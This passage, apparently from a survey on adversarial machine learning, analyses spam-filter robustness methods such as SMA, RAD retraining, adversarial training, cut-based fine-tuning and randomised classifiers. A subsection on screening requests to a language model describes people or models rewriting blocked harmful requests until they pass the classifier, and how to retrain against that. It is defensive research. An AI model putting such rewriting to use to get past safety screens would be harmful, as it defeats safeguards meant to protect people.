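The 2014 paper says SMA converges to a "locally optimal" solution. The 2018 paper drops the word "locally" and calls the method exact. The stronger claim holds if the pool contains every attack, but it can fail when the trainer generates attacks one round at a time.

A problem with two classifiers, A and B, and two attacks, a1 and a2, is enough to show this. The attacker picks whichever attack costs less:

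| Classifier | Trainer's loss under a1 | Trainer's loss under a2 | Attacker's cost of a1 | Attacker's cost of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the pool starts with only a1. In the master problem, the attacker can then use only a1, which gives a loss of 1 against A and 3 against B, so the solution is A. The exact oracle finds that the attacker's best response to A is a1, which is already in the pool, so the loop stops with a loss of 1. But against B the attacker would choose a2, and the loss would be 0.

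If the pool had started with a2, solving the master problem would have given B at once. The outcome depends on the initial pool, which SMA draws at random.

The lower bound has failed. With a worst-case attacker, adding an attack to the pool can only raise a classifier's loss, so the master problem never overestimates that loss. But a self-interested attacker may switch to a new attack that harms the trainer less. The master problem put B's loss at 3 because the pool lacked an attack that the attacker prefers to a1. Its optimal value of 1 is above the true optimum of 0, and the calculated gap is zero even though the classifier is not optimal.

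This can happen with a spam filter too. Suppose attack a1 costs the spammer 2 and a2 costs 1. Filter A blocks a2 but gives a1 a score of −1, for a loss of 2. Filter B gives a1 a score of −2, for a loss of 3, and a2 a score of 0, for a loss of 1. If the loop starts from a1, it stops at A with a loss of 2. The spammer would choose a2 against B because it is cheaper, and the loss would be 1.

The example also raises a doubt about the objective. Both filters let the spam through, and B is easier to evade. B has the lower hinge loss only because the spammer's easy attack barely crosses the threshold. That attack acts as a decoy, drawing the spammer away from a more damaging one, and it is hard to see why a trainer would want that.

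Counting errors removes the problem for both kinds of spammer. A spammer causes an error whenever some attack gets through and is worth its cost, if we count the unchanged message as an attack that costs nothing. Adding attacks to the pool can create errors but cannot remove them, so the master problem never overestimates the number of errors, and its value is a lower bound again. The programme for the least-cost spammer also becomes simpler, because it no longer has to select an attack and needs only an error variable ξᵢ with ξᵢ ≥ rₐ for every attack a within spammer i's budget. However, counting errors treats a spam message with a score of 0.01 as just as safe as one with a score of 2, so the trainer should require some minimum margin.

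The older claim of local optimality is closer to the truth. If every spammer strictly prefers one attack in the final pool to all other possible attacks, a small change in the weights won't alter those choices. The master problem then gives the correct loss for every nearby filter, and the final filter is the best of them. But minimising a loss that jumps tends to push the weights to the point where an attack stops working, as with the combined weight of −2.0 in the earlier example. At that point, a tiny change alters the spammer's choice.

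### A repair from bilevel optimisation

Alexander Mitsos and other researchers in bilevel optimisation use a different master problem that restores the lower bound. In it, the chosen attack can come from the whole attack set, not just the pool, but it must be at least as good for the attacker as every attack in the pool.

For an attacker whose cost under classifier w is u(w, x′), the new master problem is:

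minimise over w and x′ᵢ in A(xᵢ): Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), +1) + δ‖w‖₁

subject to uᵢ(w, x′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(w, a) for every attack a in message i's pool

The attacker's true best response always satisfies these constraints, because no attack in the pool can be better for the attacker. So every classifier, paired with its true best responses, is still a feasible solution with its true loss. The optimal value is therefore at most V*.

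When the pool in the example contains only a1, the attack's cost under classifier A must be at most 0. Only a1 qualifies, so the loss is 1. Under B the limit is 1, so both attacks qualify, and the solver chooses a2, which gives a loss of 0. The master problem therefore returns B with a value of 0. The oracle confirms that a2 is the attacker's best response to B, so the upper bound is also 0 and the loop stops at the right answer.

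In general, each round has three steps:

1. Solve the new master problem. This gives a classifier, a predicted attack on each malicious message and a lower bound.
2. Find the attacker's lowest cost against that classifier on each message. If every predicted attack achieves it, stop, because the predictions are true best responses and the classifier is optimal.
3. Otherwise, add the cheaper attacks that the oracle found and repeat.

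An attack found in step 3 cannot already be in the pool, because its constraint would have ruled out the higher-loss prediction. Each repetition therefore adds a new attack, so the loop must end if the attack set is finite.

The free choice turns the words in each attack into variables in the master problem, and each of these variables multiplies a weight. A linear filter with 100 spammers and 30 words therefore has 3,000 products. They can be linearised as before, and their number doesn't grow with the pool, so for this kind of filter the repaired programme isn't necessarily larger than SMA's. But the trainer has to describe the attack set and the attacker's costs as constraints, which rules out attackers available only as computer programs.

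### When several attacks suit the attacker equally

Neither master problem specifies which attack the attacker chooses when several are equally good. Such ties are common if every change counts equally. With deletions allowed, six pairs of changes get the "free" and "winner" message past the original filter. Their scores range from −0.1 to −0.7 and their losses from 1.1 to 1.7. Using a solver that minimises the trainer's loss amounts to assuming that the spammer picks the pair with a loss of 1.1, which is the optimistic reading of a bilevel problem.

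Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, take the pessimistic reading. They assume that an indifferent attacker chooses what hurts the trainer most:

minimise over w: max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

Here X contains the attacker's messages, S(w) is the set of the attacker's optimal choices against w, and F is the trainer's total loss. In the example, the pessimistic loss is 1.7. A trainer using the repaired loop can calculate a pessimistic upper bound by finding the most damaging of the attacker's optimal attacks, but the lower bound remains optimistic, so ties may leave a permanent gap between the two.

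Benfield and colleagues also limit how much the attacker can change each email. They represent an email as an embedding, a list of numbers from the language model BERT, and require the cosine similarity between the changed and original embeddings to stay above a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They show why the limit is needed with a spam message that warns of a compromised account. A reworded version had a similarity of 0.992 and gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of 0.735 but gave the attacker a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would have chosen it.

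They prove that the attacker can have many optimal choices when the prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the features. In their email application, these ties make no difference to the trainer. Both players' losses depend only on the score, and in opposite directions, so the attacker's best choices are all equally bad for the trainer, and the attacker is in effect a worst-case one. The pessimistic reading, in which the attacker breaks ties against the trainer, matters when the attacker also cares about something else, such as cost.

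The similarity limit restricts the direction of an embedding but not its length. In theory, an attacker whose score is already negative can therefore lower it indefinitely by lengthening the embedding. A trainer who uses this limit should also hold the length constant.

Instead of constraint generation, Benfield and colleagues write down equations that a local optimum must satisfy under certain technical conditions, and solve them numerically with the Levenberg–Marquardt method. Because the problem is not convex, a solution may be neither a global nor a local optimum, and the method gives no lower bound to check it against. But it handles 512 continuous features, far more than SMA's few dozen binary ones.

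Their tests used real changes over time instead of simulated attacks. They trained on the earliest 2,000 examples from each of two collections, one of 68,338 emails and a much larger one of Amazon reviews, some of them fake. They then tested on later years. The attacker controlled at most ten training examples. Both the restricted model and an earlier unrestricted one beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. On the reviews, the restricted model was consistently the best. Brückner and Scheffer's prediction game did worse than the two bilevel models on the emails in every year except 2006, and struggled to beat logistic regression on the reviews.

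These results probably overstate what a trainer could achieve in practice. Benfield and colleagues tried four sizes for the attacker's sample and three similarity thresholds, and their main comparison shows the best classifier for each test year. A trainer preparing a filter for next year's mail would have to choose among the 12 combinations without seeing that mail.

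## Adding attacks as training examples

The simplest defence against an attack is to label it malicious, put it in the training data and run the usual training program again. This needs no slack variables and no mixed-integer programme, so it works with decision trees and neural networks as well as linear filters. Li, in *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments*, a set of lecture slides, gives one round of it for a small filter that blocks any message scoring above 1.0:

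| Word | Weight before | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| mortgage | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| joy | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Oregon | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A message with "cheap" and "mortgage" scores 2.5 at first, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "joy" and "Oregon", and the message gets through with a score of 0.5. After retraining, the padded message scores 2.5 and the filter blocks it again.

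The spammer can still try other words. The unpadded message now scores 3.5, so three new words with weights of −1.0 each would bring it back to 0.5. The filter also now blocks a legitimate message about a mortgage in Oregon, whose score has risen from 0.5 to 1.5. Repeating the round deals with new padding, but each repeat can also make the filter block more legitimate mail.

### The RAD algorithm

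Operators of spam filters have long retrained on new mail, but someone has to label that mail first, and spammers adapt quickly. If the labels are crowdsourced, attackers can also corrupt them. Some developers instead generate a batch of attacks and retrain once. Li and Vorobeychik think neither approach gives much protection.

Li and colleagues turned retraining into a loop that they call RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples":

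1. Train the classifier on the original data and every attack found so far.
2. Run the attack oracle on each original malicious message.
3. If the attack is not yet on that message's list, add it to the list and to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Stop if no list has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Each attack takes the label of the message it came from, so nobody has to label it. The oracle always starts from the original message, so changes do not accumulate across rounds.

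As with constraint generation, the loop must end if the attack set is finite. In Li and colleagues' tests, when RAD met this stopping rule, it did so after 5 to 20 rounds. For 1,600 spam messages, running 20 rounds requires 32,000 attack searches and 20 ordinary training runs.

The oracle returns the original message if no attack is worthwhile. Because the lists start empty, a program that follows the published steps literally would count that message as a new attack, run an unnecessary round, and might train on the message twice. Comparing each message the oracle returns with the original as well as with the list avoids this.

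### Why the final training loss is an upper bound

When RAD stops at a classifier w, the training data already contain every attack that the oracle finds against w. The training loss therefore includes the loss on each of those attacks. It also includes the losses on older attacks, but losses are never negative, so leaving these out can only lower the total. If Pᵢ again stands for message i together with its attacks:

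training loss of w = Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of [Σ over x′ in Pᵢ of ℓ(f(x′), +1)] + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

≥ Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of ℓ(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + δ‖w‖ₚᵖ

The last line is the adversarial loss of w, which is at least V*, the lowest adversarial loss of any classifier. Li and Vorobeychik state the result as a bound on V*, but the bound on w's loss is more useful because the trainer is about to use w.

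The argument does not require a linear filter, a convex loss, or a training program that finds the global minimum, so it covers a neural network stuck at a local minimum. It also holds whatever the attacker's aims are. In the previous section, the lower bound failed because a new attack could draw a self-interested attacker away from a more harmful attack. The upper bound still holds in this case because it depends only on the attacks that the final classifier would face.

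The argument does require an oracle that returns the attacks people would really send. A search that misses the best attack breaks this condition, and a tie can break it too. In the previous section, six pairs of changes served the spammer equally well, with losses between 1.1 and 1.7. If the oracle returns the pair with a loss of 1.1 and a spammer sends a different one, the bound may be too low. Having the oracle choose the tied attack with the highest loss fixes this.

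Li and Vorobeychik describe RAD as minimising an upper bound on V*, which does not tell us how close the classifier comes to the best one. With a worst-case attacker, we can work out a limit. Suppose the training program does find global minima and no message has more than K versions in the data, including the original. For the best possible classifier, the K versions of a message together cost at most K times the worst one, so its training loss is at most K·V*. RAD's final classifier has the lowest training loss of all, so:

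V* ≤ adversarial loss of w ≤ training loss of w ≤ K·V*

After 20 rounds, K is at most 20, which is a weak guarantee. To get a number to report, a trainer should compute the adversarial loss directly, counting only the oracle's latest attack on each message. This loss is never higher than the final training loss and is available in every round.

### Paying for every attack

The factor K arises because retraining adds up losses that a shared slack variable counts only once. If a message and its ten attacks each have a loss of 0.2, their total loss is 2.2 under retraining and 0.2 under the slack formulation.

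This changes how much added loss on legitimate mail the trainer will accept. Raising the filter's constant by 0.1 lowers all 11 losses by 0.1, which reduces the total loss by 1.1 in retraining but only by 0.1 in the slack formulation. In both, it also adds 0.1 for every legitimate message that scores above −1. To lower the loss on this one spam message, the slack formulation would therefore accept the added loss on at most one legitimate message, while retraining would accept it on up to 11.

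The spam filter from the first section can show the effect on false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter blocks. Suppose the spammer has padded the message containing "free" and "winner" in ten ways, each with "meeting" and a different word whose weight is now zero. Five legitimate messages ask whether someone is free for a meeting about a job offer. They contain "free", "meeting" and "offer", which has a weight of 0.3. If we hold everything else fixed and ignore the penalty, only the weight of "meeting" is left to choose:

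| | Weight of −1.0 | Weight of −2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each padded spam message | 1.0 (blocked) | −0.3 (gets through) |
| Score of each legitimate message | 0.3 (blocked) | −1.0 (gets through) |
| Total loss with one slack for the spam | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Total loss in retraining | 6.5 | 13.0 |

The slack formulation chooses −2.3, lets one spam message through and delivers all five legitimate ones. Retraining chooses −1.0 and blocks everything.

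When some classifier can bring every loss to zero, minimizing the sum of the losses gives the same result as minimizing their maximum. On the three-feature example, RAD can pass through the same four classifiers as constraint generation and end at (1,1,1). The two methods differ when spam and legitimate mail overlap. Messages that the filter cannot defend well also tend to collect a new attack in every round, so retraining gives them the most weight. These may be the messages that look most like legitimate mail.

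Li and colleagues acknowledge that RAD gives malicious examples more weight, but they found it was never significantly worse than ordinary training when there were no attacks, and sometimes better. They suggest that the added examples help the classifier generalise. However, their graphs for this comparison use handwritten digits, which they found far easier to separate than the Enron email. The sum and the maximum should give similar classifiers on data that separate easily, so the result is weak evidence about spam.

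A trainer should therefore measure false positives on separate legitimate mail after each round. Moving the threshold afterwards can reduce them, but it also changes the classifier, so the trainer has to run the oracle again before claiming any bound.

### Reweighting and deleting attacks

Li and Vorobeychik warn that reweighting or removing attacks to restore the original balance loses the guarantee. Suppose each of the 11 versions gets a weight of 1/11, so that together they count as one message. If the attacker's best response has a loss of 1.1 and the other ten versions have none, the training loss includes only the average, 0.1, for a message on which the trainer's loss will be 1.1.

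A weaker guarantee does survive. If the loop has stopped and no message has more than K versions, multiplying the reweighted training loss by K restores at least full weight to every attack. The product is then an upper bound on the adversarial loss by the same argument as before. With a worst-case attacker, the reweighted loss is also useful without the multiplication. An average is never above the maximum, so every classifier's reweighted loss is at most its adversarial loss. If v is the lowest reweighted loss that any classifier can achieve, then:

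v ≤ V* ≤ K·v

In the example with five legitimate messages, averaging over the 11 versions reduces the spam's penalty at a weight of −2.3 from 13.0 to about 1.2, so the trainer would make the same choice as with a slack.

Equal weights can put too little weight on an attack that still works. If one attack works and 19 others no longer do, the working one has a weight of only 1/20. After each training run, the trainer can instead raise the weights of the attacks with the highest losses and lower the rest, keeping the total for each message at 1. When the loss is convex, some choice of weights gives the weighted training problem the same optimal value as the master problem. A learner that accepts weighted examples can then approximate constraint generation without slack variables.

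Another option is to leave the attacks unchanged and give legitimate messages more weight. This only adds to the training loss, so the original proof still holds, but with a looser bound.

Deleting attacks is riskier, because a deleted attack may matter again later. If the program keeps no record of it, the loop can cycle, as in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. If the program does keep a record, in order to skip duplicates, the loop can stop while a working attack is missing from the training data.

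Other versions of retraining lose the guarantee because of how they search for attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), on malware detection, describes a loop that attacks several malicious samples from the training data, adds all the results and retrains. Samples that the search never attacks have no best response in the data, so the bound does not cover them. The paper also presents iterative retraining as free of assumptions about the detector or the attacker. This is fair for the detector, since the method works with any learner, but choosing an attack search involves assumptions about the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik accept that RAD needs some model of the attacker during training.

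### Results on email and digits

In their main tests, Li and colleagues gave the attacker this cost for changing a message x into x′:

c(x′, x) = exp(λ·√(1 + Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²))

The number λ sets how quickly the attacker's penalty grows with more changes, so a low λ means a strong attacker. With binary features and λ = 1, one change raises the penalty by about 1.4 and ten changes raise it by about 25. With λ = 0.1, the increases are only 0.05 and 0.29.

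The previous section's comparison of RAD with SMA, on Enron email with 30 words, measured performance by the F₁ score, which is high only if the filter catches most of the spam and most of what it blocks is spam. RAD's score came closest to SMA's when the attacker faced a non-trivial penalty for making changes, and an ordinary support vector machine was much easier to evade. RAD was faster than SMA, as expected, because it solves only an ordinary training problem in each round.

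Oddly, the classifier performed better against attackers of some intermediate strength than against attackers too weak to matter. Kantchelian and colleagues had seen something similar. Li and colleagues think that training on attacks makes the classifier less sensitive to noise in ordinary data.

For larger tests, they used 2,000 features on Enron emails and 784 on images of digits. They retrained logistic regression, linear support vector machines and neural networks, plus naive Bayes on the binary version of the email data. Without retraining, performance fell sharply as λ decreased, especially on email. With RAD, accuracy, precision and recall on the continuous data stayed very high and hardly depended on λ. Neural networks were initially harder to evade than linear models when the features were continuous, but a three-layer network was the easiest to evade when they were binary. Retraining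 helped in both cases.

RAD also works with more than two classes. In one test, images of the digits 1 and 4 stood in for malicious messages, and the attacker wanted the classifier to label them as 2 or 7. The oracle searches for an attack towards each target label and keeps the best, so a search takes more computation when there are more targets. After retraining, a support vector machine and a three-layer network both had near-perfect accuracy under attack.

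These results establish that RAD, unlike SMA, runs at a useful size. They are weaker evidence of how good its classifiers are. In the main tests the attacker behaved as the trainer had assumed, so the flat curves show that RAD can defeat the attacker it trained against. The comparison with SMA stops at 30 words, and nobody has an exact solution for 2,000 features, so we don't know how far RAD is from the optimum at that size.

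### Adversarial training of neural networks

RAD retrains after each round of attacks, which is expensive for a neural network. The usual alternative, adversarial training, mixes the attacks into the training itself. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an early version in 2014. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Search for an attack on each one against the current weights.
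3. Take one gradient step that lowers the loss on these attacks, usually along with the loss on the originals.
4. Discard the attacks and take the next batch.

The search has to be quick because it runs at every step. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and moves every feature by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the worst attack in a box for a linear classifier, the same attack used to derive the closed formula in the second section, but only an approximation for a neural network. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (Zhao and Kronqvist, 2024) describes projected gradient descent as the main algorithm for adversarial training. This is the many-step search that the fourth section called projected gradient ascent. It finds stronger attacks than the fast gradient sign method but takes much more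 computation. With 50 steps per attack, one pass through 60,000 images requires three million gradient computations for the attacks alone.

Discarding old attacks saves memory and keeps each pass the same length, but the trainer no longer has a list of past attacks to check the classifier against. In the three-feature example, if the trainer solves the whole training problem using only the latest attack, the weights can alternate between (2,0,0) and (0,2,0) forever, with an adversarial loss of 2.2 each time.

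Small gradient steps avoid this. Suppose the trainer starts from (2,0,0), finds the worst deletion at each step and uses a step size of 0.1. While the attacker deletes feature 1, the other two weights grow by about 0.09 per step and the first shrinks by 0.01. After 11 steps the weights are (1.89, 1, 1), and the objective is 0.389. After about 100 steps the objective stays within 0.03 of the optimum of 0.3. Each step is too small to undo the earlier ones, so the weights preserve what the classifier learned from the discarded attacks.

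This works because the problem is convex, as in the pool-free algorithm of Teo and colleagues. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, and a training step that blocks current attacks may make the network vulnerable to earlier ones again. The trainer also loses the stopping rule and the upper bound. RAD's bound requires the training data to include every current best response, and a loss averaged over attacks on earlier versions of the network does not give such a bound for the final version. Li and Vorobeychik make this criticism of Goodfellow and colleagues and of a 2017 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They consider the missing guarantee a bigger problem when attacks replace the original examples, as in the 2017 paper.

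They also describe a compromise in which the trainer keeps the lists of attacks but uses gradient steps only to fit newly added ones, one at a time, until the process converges. This avoids training from scratch in every round. But steps taken only on new attacks can raise the losses on old ones, so the trainer should compute the final training loss on the whole list. That total is a valid upper bound even if the steps did not minimise it.

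### Fine-tuning a network with cuts

Zhao and Kronqvist bring constraints back to neural networks. They start with a trained network and between 10 and 50 attacks that fool it, and look for the smallest change to its weights that corrects them. If ŵ stands for the original weights and f_j for the network's score for label j, the problem is:

minimise over w: ‖w − ŵ‖²

subject to:

- f_y(x′; w) ≥ f_j(x′; w) + a small margin, for every attack x′ with true label y and every other label j
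- training loss of w ≤ training loss of ŵ

With 50 attacks and ten labels, this gives 450 constraints on the attacks. The scores are complicated functions of the weights, so the method replaces each constraint by its tangent at the current weights, as Kelley did. The tangents are linear, which makes the approximate problem a quadratic programme. The method solves this programme to get new weights, adds tangents at those weights, and repeats the cycle 20 times. The largest problems have about 9,000 tangents by the end.

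Unlike the cuts in the rest of constraint generation, the cuts in this method describe the same 50 attacks more accurately each round, without any search for new ones.

The cuts can also remove good solutions, because the constraints are not convex. For example, with a single weight w, the constraint 1 − w² ≤ 0 allows any w of at least 1 or at most −1. The tangent at w = 0.5 allows only w ≥ 1.25, which rules out all the negative solutions and those between 1 and 1.25. Zhao and Kronqvist accept that their method may not converge. To protect against bad steps, they also test ten points between the original weights and each new solution. They discard a candidate if another is at least as good on both training loss and violation of the attack constraints, and better on at least one. They then choose among the rest by a weighted sum of the two.

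They compared the method with adding the same number of attacks to the training data, on images of digits and on small colour photographs. They attacked test images with projected gradient descent. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, with 50 attacks in training:

| Network | Test images | Original | Attacks added to the data | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 40,908 parameters | unchanged | 97.81 | 98.02 | 97.82 |
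| | attacked | 3.74 | 3.36 | 62.39 |
| Digits, 162,710 parameters | unchanged | 98.55 | 98.74 | 98.46 |
| | attacked | 4.02 | 5.53 | 65.94 |
| Photographs, 174,970 parameters | unchanged | 82.79 | 75.54 | 82.34 |
| | attacked | 30.50 | 33.00 | 43.50 |

The gains on digits are large for so few attacks. Even ten, one for each digit, raised the larger network's accuracy under attack to about 46%. A constraint must hold however many ordinary examples there are, whereas 50 extra examples among 60,000 are less than 0.1% of the data and barely affect an average.

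That also makes the comparison favorable to the cuts. RAD would give the added attacks more weight and repeat the search after retraining. Zhao and Kronqvist did neither, so we can't tell from the table whether cuts beat RAD. The figures for cuts also come from whichever of three settings of the weighted sum did best on the test images. On the larger digit network, the other two settings gave 64.33% and 57.70%.

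The method also doesn't save much searching, because Zhao and Kronqvist attacked the whole training set before picking the attacks that violated the constraints most. Fine-tuning was slow too, taking two to nine hours for the larger digit network and 19 to 30 hours for the photograph network on a laptop, without a graphics processor. Zhao and Kronqvist expect parallel computing to shorten this considerably.

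Some finite set of attacks is provably enough to make the network fully robust on the training images it already classifies correctly, provided that the problem has a solution for that set. If the network's scores cannot change too quickly, correcting one attack by a margin also corrects a small region around it, and finitely many such regions cover the attack set. But the number of attacks needed can be enormous. Suppose the margin is 0.00001 and the scores change by no more than the largest change to any pixel. Each region then extends 0.00001 in every direction, and covering all changes of up to 0.1 in 784 pixels would take 10³¹³⁶ attacks per image.

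Zhao and Kronqvist also tried to enlarge the protected regions by adding a term to each cut, similar to the closed formulas in the second section. The term reduced the violations faster but left the final accuracy about the same. A more promising extension is to attack the tuned network and add the new attacks to the constraints. Attacks still succeeded on about a third of the test images, so new ones would be easy to find.

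### When the attacks are free text

A classifier can screen requests to a language model and block requests for help causing harm. The attack oracle for such a classifier could be a group of people, or another model, rewriting blocked requests until they get through. RAD suits this setting because it needs no equations for the attack set, but three of its steps need changes.

RAD stops when the oracle returns only attacks that are already on the lists. Someone who rewrites requests freely will hardly ever produce the same text twice, so RAD would never stop. But the proof still holds if each new attack's loss is no higher than the total loss on that request's list. If the trainer stops when no new attack exceeds that total by more than a tolerance ε, the adversarial loss is at most the training loss plus ε for each malicious request. With 500 malicious requests and a tolerance of 0.01, that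 adds at most 5 to the bound. The same test works for continuous features, where exact repeats are also rare.

A person or a separate test also has to confirm that each attack would still serve the attacker, because a rewritten request may get through only because it is no longer harmful. If the program labels it malicious anyway, the classifier learns to block harmless requests, and every later round reinforces the mistake.

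Rewriting can produce hundreds of versions of one request, and plain retraining counts each one as a full example. Giving the versions of each original request weights that add up to 1 prevents this, but yields the weaker bound. Adding harmless requests in the same style as the attacks also helps. Without them, the classifier can lower its loss by treating the style itself as malicious, just as Li's retrained filter penalised anyone who wrote about a mortgage in Oregon. Extra harmless examples only add to the training loss, so the upper bound remains valid.

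## Classifiers that randomise

Each method so far produces a single classifier, and an attacker who knows it can look for its weak point. A trainer can instead keep several classifiers and draw one at random for each message. The attacker then has to choose an attack without knowing which classifier will classify the message.

### When a mixture beats any single classifier

Suppose a mail server has time to run only one of two filters on each message. Filter A reads the words and filter B checks the links. A spammer can reword the message, which gets it past A, or disguise the link, which gets it past B, but doing both would spoil the message. The loss is 1 if the spam gets through and 0 if it doesn't:

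| Filter used | Loss if reworded | Loss if link disguised | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No other mixture does as well. If the server runs A 60% of the time, the spammer rewords the message and gets through 60% of the time.

Mixing gains nothing, however, when the filters are linear, the trainer uses the hinge loss and the attacker is worst-case. The trainer can average the filters' weights into one filter, and because the hinge loss is convex, that filter's loss on any attack is at most the mixture's average loss. If two filters give an attack scores of −1 and 3, their losses are 2 and 0, an average of 1. The averaged filter gives the attack a score of 1, for a loss of 0. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if the loss and the set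 of classifiers are convex and the attacker can use any randomised attack within a distance limit, there is an equilibrium in which the trainer uses a single classifier.

Error counts are not convex, so averaging classifiers can fail. If one filter gives attack a a score of −3 and attack b a score of 1, and another filter does the reverse, the averaged filter gives both attacks −1 and lets both through. Randomising is therefore most useful when the trainer counts errors, or when the classifiers cannot be averaged, as with decision trees.

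Randomising can also help against self-interested attackers. A rational attacker can stay just below a fixed detection threshold, so *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* analyses random thresholds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that the defender has to randomise, but only over a small set of simple classifiers. Each classifier blocks any attack whose benefit to the attacker is above that classifier's threshold, so more of them block the more valuable attacks. If an attack worth 10 gets through half as often as one worth 5, and failure carries no penalty, the attacker's expected gain is the same for both.

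In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017), both players randomise. The resulting classifiers traded off detection against false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers did on handwritten digits, spam and malware, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in the design.

### Adding strategies for both players

Two filters and two attacks make an easy game to solve, but a trainer may have far too many of both to list. The double oracle algorithm builds up a short list of each. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a building without knowing where an opponent has hidden cameras. For classifiers, each round has four steps:

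1. Solve the small game between the classifiers and attacks found so far. This gives a mixture of classifiers and a mixture of attacks.
2. Find the best classifier against that mixture of attacks. Its loss is a lower bound on the value of the full game, because no classifier or mixture of classifiers can do better against those attacks.
3. Find the most damaging attack on the mixture of classifiers. Its loss is an upper bound, because the trainer can limit the loss to that amount by using the mixture.
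4. Add the new classifier and the new attack to their pools. If both pools already contain them, stop.

Step 2 is ordinary training with each attack weighted by its probability. In the one-sided loop of the third section, the master problem optimises over all the classifiers at once, so only the attacks need a pool.

If the algorithm starts with filter A and the rewording attack, it finishes in three rounds:

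| Round | Filters in pool | Attacks in pool | Solution of small game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reword | A against reword | 0 | 1 | B |
| 2 | A, B | reword | B against reword | 0 | 1 | disguise link |
| 3 | A, B | reword, disguise link | even mixture of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |

When neither player can add anything, the solution of the small game is an equilibrium of the full game. The best classifier against the attack mixture is already in the pool, so no classifier has a lower loss against that mixture than the small game's value. By the same reasoning, no attack causes a higher loss against the classifier mixture. As with the one-sided loop, the algorithm must reach this point if the numbers of classifiers and attacks are finite.

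In the worst case the double oracle adds every strategy and takes longer than solving the full game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected many strategies never to enter the pools, such as paths that take the robot far out of its way. With 92 possible camera placements on a grid of 135 by 113 cells, a standard solver took 8,713 seconds on the full problem, partly because it was running out of memory. The double oracle took 18 seconds and 30 rounds. On a much smaller grid, where memory was less of a concern, the standard solver took 57 seconds and the double oracle took 2.

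### Infinite sets and approximate answers

That proof does not cover a linear filter with continuous weights, because there are infinitely many such filters. But if the loss changes continuously with the classifier and the attack, and both come from closed and bounded sets, the distance argument from the third section still applies. After enough rounds, the new classifier and attack must both be close to a pair added earlier, so neither can improve much on the small game. The two bounds therefore get arbitrarily close, although they may never meet.

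The argument fails for an error count, which jumps from 0 to 1. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies errors when the trainer has a finite set of classifiers and the attacker has infinitely many attacks. An attack affects the errors only through the labels that the classifiers give the changed input. With n classifiers and k labels, there are at most kⁿ combinations of labels, so the game is effectively finite and the double oracle ends.

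Perdomo and Singer solve it with multiplicative weights instead. This method starts with equal probabilities for all the classifiers, finds the best attack on the mixture, lowers the probability of every classifier that the attack fools, and repeats. The answer is the average of the probabilities over all the rounds. With filters A and B, the probabilities swing around one half, much like the alternation that Dalvi and colleagues saw, but their average is close to the best mixture. To get within δ of the equilibrium value, the method needs a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/δ².

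Finding the best attack on a mixture is harder than attacking one classifier, because one attack should fool as many of the mixture's classifiers as possible. Perdomo and Singer prove that this is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers with two labels. They use a projected gradient search instead, and prove that it comes close to the best attack if some permitted attack fools every classifier. But any mixture then has a worst-case loss of 1 on the message, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where randomising could help. In their experiments, the search was also effective when no such attack existed.

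Approximate searches give only a range for the value of the full game. Suppose the training program comes within α of the lowest loss and the attack search comes within β of the highest. If neither improves on the small game's value v, the full game's value is between v − α and v + β.

### Choosing the probabilities directly

A trainer can choose a probability of blocking each possible input instead of mixing classifiers. Li and Vorobeychik take this approach in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015). They use learning only to infer what attackers want. They then use a separate optimisation to choose what to do with each input, accounting for evasion and operational constraints, which might include how many messages staff can inspect.

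This leads to a very large linear programme. In a simple version, q(x) is the probability of blocking input x, and g(x′, x) is what the attacker gains if x′ gets through in place of x:

minimise over q and v: Σ over benign i of q(xᵢ) + Σ over malicious i of vᵢ

subject to vᵢ ≥ (1 − q(x′))·g(x′, xᵢ) for every x′ in A(xᵢ), and 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x

The gains are known numbers, so the programme is linear in q and v. A limit on the average of q would add one more linear constraint. But the programme has an unknown for every possible input, and 30 binary features give over a billion possible inputs.

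Li and Vorobeychik shrink the linear programme by building q from parity functions. A parity function equals 1 if a message contains an even number of words from a particular set and −1 if it contains an odd number. A weighted sum of parity functions can represent any q. For example, 0.5 − 0.5·parity("free", "winner") blocks messages that contain exactly one of the two words and allows all other messages. An arbitrary q takes as many parity functions as there are inputs, so Li and Vorobeychik estimate a small set that is enough for the decision at hand. The weights of these functions replace the values of q as unknowns, and the programme stays linear.

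Li and Vorobeychik generate the attack constraints as in the earlier loops, using the attacker's best response to the current q. They call the resulting decisions near-optimal and report extensive experiments in support. When the search finds no violated constraint, though, q is best only among the decisions that the chosen parity functions can represent, and its quality also depends on how well the learning step has estimated the attackers' aims.

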